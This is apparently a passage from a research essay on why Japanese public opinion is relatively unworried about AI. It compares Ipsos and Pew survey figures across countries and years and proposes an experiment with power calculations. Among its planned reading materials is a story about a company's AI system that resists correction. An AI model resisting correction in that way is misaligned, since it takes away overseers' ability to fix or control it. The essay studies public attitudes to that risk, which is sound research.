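The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, calls Japanese opinion about AI "strikingly pessimistic." It suggests three causes: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in the authorities, and low use of AI combined with worries about using it.

The foundation contrasts Japan with more enthusiastic Asian countries such as China, while Ito and Benzon, proponents of the friendly-robot explanation, contrasted it with the West. The foundation acknowledges that Japanese opinion resembles opinion in several Western countries. The foundation also mainly describes low hopes, since few Japanese respondents expected AI to improve their lives or society. People who expect little benefit from AI may also expect little harm, and in the 2024 Ipsos survey the foundation relies on, only 25 per cent of Japanese respondents said AI products made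 them nervous.

If the foundation is right about the causes, Japan's low nervousness about AI is harder to explain. People who expect the economy to decline, distrust the government and know little about AI should be more afraid of it, and the foundation cites research that links worry about job security with more negative views of AI. Something else in Japan would have to outweigh these causes to keep nervousness at less than half the American level. Friendly robots could be part of it, even though the foundation's article seems to contradict that explanation.

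Distrust explains the figures especially poorly, as it did in Pew's survey. Ipsos thought that Americans' low trust in their government to regulate AI could explain some of their nervousness, but in 2025 trust was about as low in Japan (32 per cent) as in the United States (31 per cent).

Low use of AI could raise or lower concern. About 19 per cent of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30 to 55 per cent in other countries with comparable data, according to OECD figures quoted by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. About 40 per cent of people who didn't use AI said they had no need of it. The foundation thinks unfamiliarity makes people more pessimistic, but someone who has never seen a chatbot write a working program may also find it absurd that AI could take over the world. Wider use should make people in Japan calmer if the first explanation is right, and more worried if the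 second is.

### Official priorities and abstract arguments

Japanese governments have promoted AI since about 2016, mainly to keep the economy competitive and make up for a shortage of workers. In the national AI plan of December 2025, the government warns that "Japan cannot afford to fall behind", and the AI law that parliament passed that year contains no penalties. Because the government fears having too little AI, it has little reason to dwell on how AI could end humanity.

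At the CSIS event in Washington, Hiroki Habuka described a view of risk that also largely leaves out catastrophe. On this view, AI mostly makes existing risks worse, so the ministries already responsible for cars, medicine or banking can deal with it under existing laws. That is sensible for a faulty medical device, but no ministry already regulates the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, so this system could easily leave no one responsible for it.

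Habuka regarded the 2024 proposals to regulate the most powerful models as an exception, probably influenced by developments in Europe and the United States. If so, official interest in extreme risks rose and fell with foreign politics. This explains officials' behaviour better than a love of robots does, but it explains less about ordinary people, most of whom don't trust the government to regulate AI.

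Some people who promote AI safety in Tokyo have suspected that the way the argument is usually made puts Japanese audiences off. It moves from general premises about intelligence and goals to a particular disaster that nobody has seen. These advocates think listeners in Japan respond better to a warning that starts from familiar circumstances, such as a high chance of social disruption, and ends with a practical step, such as gathering more information. The worries the Sasakawa Peace Foundation found in Japan fit this idea. They include leaks of personal data, unreliable answers, copyright and harm to students' thinking, which are all easy to picture.

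But Americans worry about such things too, so a list of Japanese worries can't show that Japan is different. The ideas that Japanese people dislike abstract arguments and won't contradict their superiors are also claims about national character. Anyone who rejects the friendly-robot explanation as cultural essentialism should ask for the same kind of evidence before accepting either of them.

### Calm countries without Doraemon

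People who didn't grow up in Japan can also have little concern about AI. In the 2025 survey by Poushter and colleagues, five of the other 24 countries had a smaller share than Japan of people who were more concerned than excited about AI. Some of this difference comes from people who gave no answer, about a quarter of the sample in India. Among those who answered, 16 per cent were more concerned than excited in South Korea, 25 per cent in Israel, 26 per cent in India, 28 per cent in Japan and 29 per cent in Germany.

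The table gives the published figures, including people who didn't answer, for four calm countries and the United States.

| Country | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Heard a lot about AI | Trust their own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 21% | 55% |
| Israel | 21% | 29% | 36% | 72% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 51% | 70% |
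| United States | 50% | 10% | 47% | 44% |

Japan can look unique or ordinary depending on the poll. Germans and Japanese gave almost identical answers about concern and excitement, but AI products made 46 per cent of Germans nervous in the 2025 Ipsos survey, compared with 29 per cent of Japanese respondents. South Koreans were less concerned than the Japanese in Pew's survey but more nervous in Ipsos's, at 40 per cent.

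Israel is the hardest case for the friendly-robot explanation because its people are calm on both measures. Japan was the least nervous country in the 2025 Ipsos survey by 11 points, but that survey didn't include Israel. In 2026, 30 per cent of Israelis were nervous, compared with 31 per cent of people in Japan and 37 per cent in Poland. Yet Israel has no local equivalent of Astro Boy, and its majority religion, Judaism, is one of the traditions that Ito's professor blamed for making people uneasy about machines with spirits.

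Defenders of the friendly-robot explanation can reply that Israelis are calm for other reasons, and the table supports this. Israelis are much more excited about AI than the Japanese, and much more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust could help explain the calm in Germany too, but hardly in Japan. Different causes can produce the same level of concern, so although Israel shows that friendly robots aren't necessary for low concern, they could still be the cause in Japan.

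Even so, the comparison makes the friendly-robot explanation less likely. Other countries are calm too, and ordinary differences in politics, work and news coverage seem able to produce levels of concern like Japan's. Japan has those differences as well, so its calm may not need an unusual cause.

South Koreans are more nervous than the Japanese about AI products, even though children in South Korea have also watched Astro Boy and Doraemon. Defenders of the friendly-robot theory would need to explain this difference. They would also have to say how much exposure to Japanese cartoons is enough to reduce concern, preferably before looking at the poll results.

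A public that is calm about AI products may not be calm about AI getting out of control. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported an Ipsos survey of 34 countries in which an average of 27 per cent thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. The share was significantly higher in China, India and Indonesia. Yet in late 2021, only 30 per cent of Chinese respondents had told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, nine points below the average. The Chinese public was therefore relatively relaxed about AI products but unusually likely to expect trouble from a rogue AI, and the same could be true of Japan.

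### What changed between 2021 and 2026

The share of Japanese respondents who told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous has risen by more than half since 2021, but Astro Boy and Shinto haven't changed much in that time.

| | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20% | 23% | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| United States | 52% | 63% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Gap in points | 32 | 40 | 39 | 35 | 33 |

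With about 1,000 Japanese respondents in each survey, the margin of error for the difference between the first and last figures would be about 4 points, so chance can't explain an 11-point rise. A stable culture can't explain the rise alone either, but the cultural explanation only has to account for why Japan is calmer than the United States at any given time. News about AI could have made people in both countries more nervous while culture kept the Japanese level lower. In that case the gap between the countries should stay the same, and it barely changed, from 32 points to 33.

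The changes in between are harder for these explanations to account for. American nervousness jumped by 11 points around the arrival of ChatGPT and then stopped rising, while Japanese nervousness barely moved at first and then rose steadily. This delay is consistent with the debate reaching Japan late or people there being slower to start using AI. The rise in Japan also counts against the hope that familiarity will reassure people, since it happened while more people were using chatbots. But many other things happened in those years, and five surveys can't separate their effects.

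If Japan is simply catching up, the gap should keep shrinking in future surveys, but if culture holds Japanese nervousness down, the gap should level off well above zero. It has shrunk by about 7 points in the three years since 2023. At that rate it would take another fourteen years to close, so researchers would do better to look for other tests.

### Who in Japan should be calm

Comparing groups within Japan can help tell these explanations apart. If people are calm because they have hardly heard of AI, those who have heard the most about it should worry most. In Pew's survey, 77 per cent of Japanese adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 50 and over, but the younger group was much less concerned. This is evidence against unfamiliarity with AI as the explanation, but people could still be calm because they haven't heard the warnings about it.

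Young people in Japan aren't especially calm by international standards either. Among people under 35, 14 per cent were mainly concerned in both Japan and Israel, 18 per cent in Greece and 20 per cent in Germany. In Greece, 59 per cent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, so something all Greeks share can't explain why the young are calm. Young Americans, at 47 per cent, and young Australians, at 42 per cent, stand out for their concern.

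More useful comparisons would involve the supposed causes themselves.

| Explanation | Who in Japan should be least worried about AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Friendly robots | People who watched the most robot cartoons as children |
| Animism | People who treat objects as if they had spirits |
| Secure work | Permanent employees of companies that are short of staff |
| Debate mostly in English | People who read only Japanese |
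| Few local advocates | People who have never met the argument in any language |
| Low use of AI | People who rarely use it |
| Focus on competitiveness | People who follow and trust official messages about AI |
| Preference for concrete risks | People who have heard only an abstract version of the warning |
| Deference | Nobody in particular, but junior staff should hide their worries |

A poll could test most of these explanations, but the results would be hard to interpret. Japanese people who read English easily are also likely to be better educated and to use AI more. People who know the argument may have looked for it because they were already anxious, so finding that they worry more wouldn't show that the argument caused their worry. An experiment in which people are randomly chosen to hear the argument could test that.

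### A study that could decide between them

The study would have two stages and take place in Japan, the United States and Israel. Including Israel would show how people react in a country that is calm about AI but doesn't have Japan's stories about friendly robots. Researchers would match the three samples by age, sex, education and type of employment.

The first stage is a questionnaire that would begin by asking people to describe in their own words what could go badly wrong with AI, before any mention of a takeover. Pew Research Center (2025) illustrates its description of AI with recognising speech or pictures, which wouldn't be enough here, so participants would need a definition of superintelligence that doesn't mention robots. The 2021 Ipsos survey described AI as "computers and robots" doing things that require human intelligence, which could have led people who like robots to give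 calmer answers.

The researchers would then measure:

- childhood viewing, from a list of programmes that includes a few invented titles, to catch people who tick everything
- animist belief, including habits such as thanking objects or taking a doll to a temple
- exposure to the warnings, by showing short summaries of several arguments, one of them invented, and asking which ones people had met before
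- use of AI, job security and trust in the government
- concern, by asking how likely an AI takeover is, how bad it would be, and how people would divide 100 points among several global risks

Asking respondents to divide points would help control for response style, because even people who tend to disagree with survey statements have to give the points to something. The researchers would also ask whether respondents would raise the subject with their boss, to test the explanation based on deference.

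The experiment would follow two weeks later. A random third of each sample would read an article about AI that contains no warning. Another third would read the standard argument about goals and power in general terms, and the rest would read the same argument as a story about a particular company whose system resists correction. Native speakers would write each version, since a clumsy translation could make the argument seem foreign. Everyone would answer the questions about concern again right after reading and a month later.

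The sample would have to be fairly large, because the important question is whether the warning has a different effect on different groups. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two such effects, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (5.6 / 0.2)² = 784

Adjusting for people's first-stage answers would reduce the number of participants needed. If those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, about 400 people per group would be enough. The study would need 1,200 participants in each of the other countries and 2,400 in Japan, where each of the three articles would have 400 readers who had watched many robot cartoons and 400 who had watched few.

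These results would favour one explanation over the others:

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| People who have never met the argument are equally worried in Japan and the United States at the start | Little exposure to the debate |
| The warning raises concern much more in Japan and closes most of the gap | Little exposure to the debate |
| Within Japan, the warning has less effect on people who watched more friendly robots | Friendly robots |
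| Within Japan, it has less effect on people with more animist beliefs or habits | Animism |
| The story affects Japanese readers more than the general argument does, and Americans respond equally to both | Preference for concrete risks |
| Japanese people in secure jobs are calmer than others, before and after the warning | Secure work |
| Japanese participants are as worried as Americans but less willing to tell their boss | Deference |

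More than one of these could happen, so the researchers should also work out how much of the gap each cause explains. They would compare the gap in concern at the start with the gap that remains after adjusting for a particular cause:

share explained = (original gap − remaining gap) / original gap

Suppose Japanese participants' average concern was 0.50 standard deviations below Americans' before any adjustment. If adjusting for cartoons and animism reduced the gap to 0.45, these would explain 10 per cent of it. That would be enough to support the weak version of the friendly-robot explanation, but far too little for the strong one. If adjusting instead for earlier exposure to the warnings reduced the gap from 0.50 to 0.20, that exposure would explain 60 per cent. These shares could overlap, because people who watched many robot cartoons may also have read more about AI.

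If everyone ignored the warning, the result would be hard to interpret, because the article might just be dull. The researchers should also look separately at the answers about how bad a takeover would be, because friendly robots may make a takeover seem less terrible without making it seem less likely.

Childhood viewing is the hardest thing to measure. Nearly everyone in Japan has seen some *Doraemon*, and the few who haven't may have been raised differently in other ways. People who like robots may also remember watching more than they did. Researchers could partly avoid these problems by using old television schedules to find areas where the programme was hard to watch. Some prefectures had no local station from the network that makes *Doraemon* until the 1990s, although other stations may have carried it. If people who grew up in areas with little access are no more worried about AI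 than people of the same age from elsewhere, the programme probably had little effect on how much they worry.

The opening questionnaire would be worth running even if nobody paid for the rest. A polling company could ask 1,000 people each in Japan and the United States whether they had ever heard the argument that AI might escape human control, and how worried they were. If Americans who had never heard it were as calm as Japanese people who hadn't, friendly robots would explain very little of the difference in concern between the two countries.
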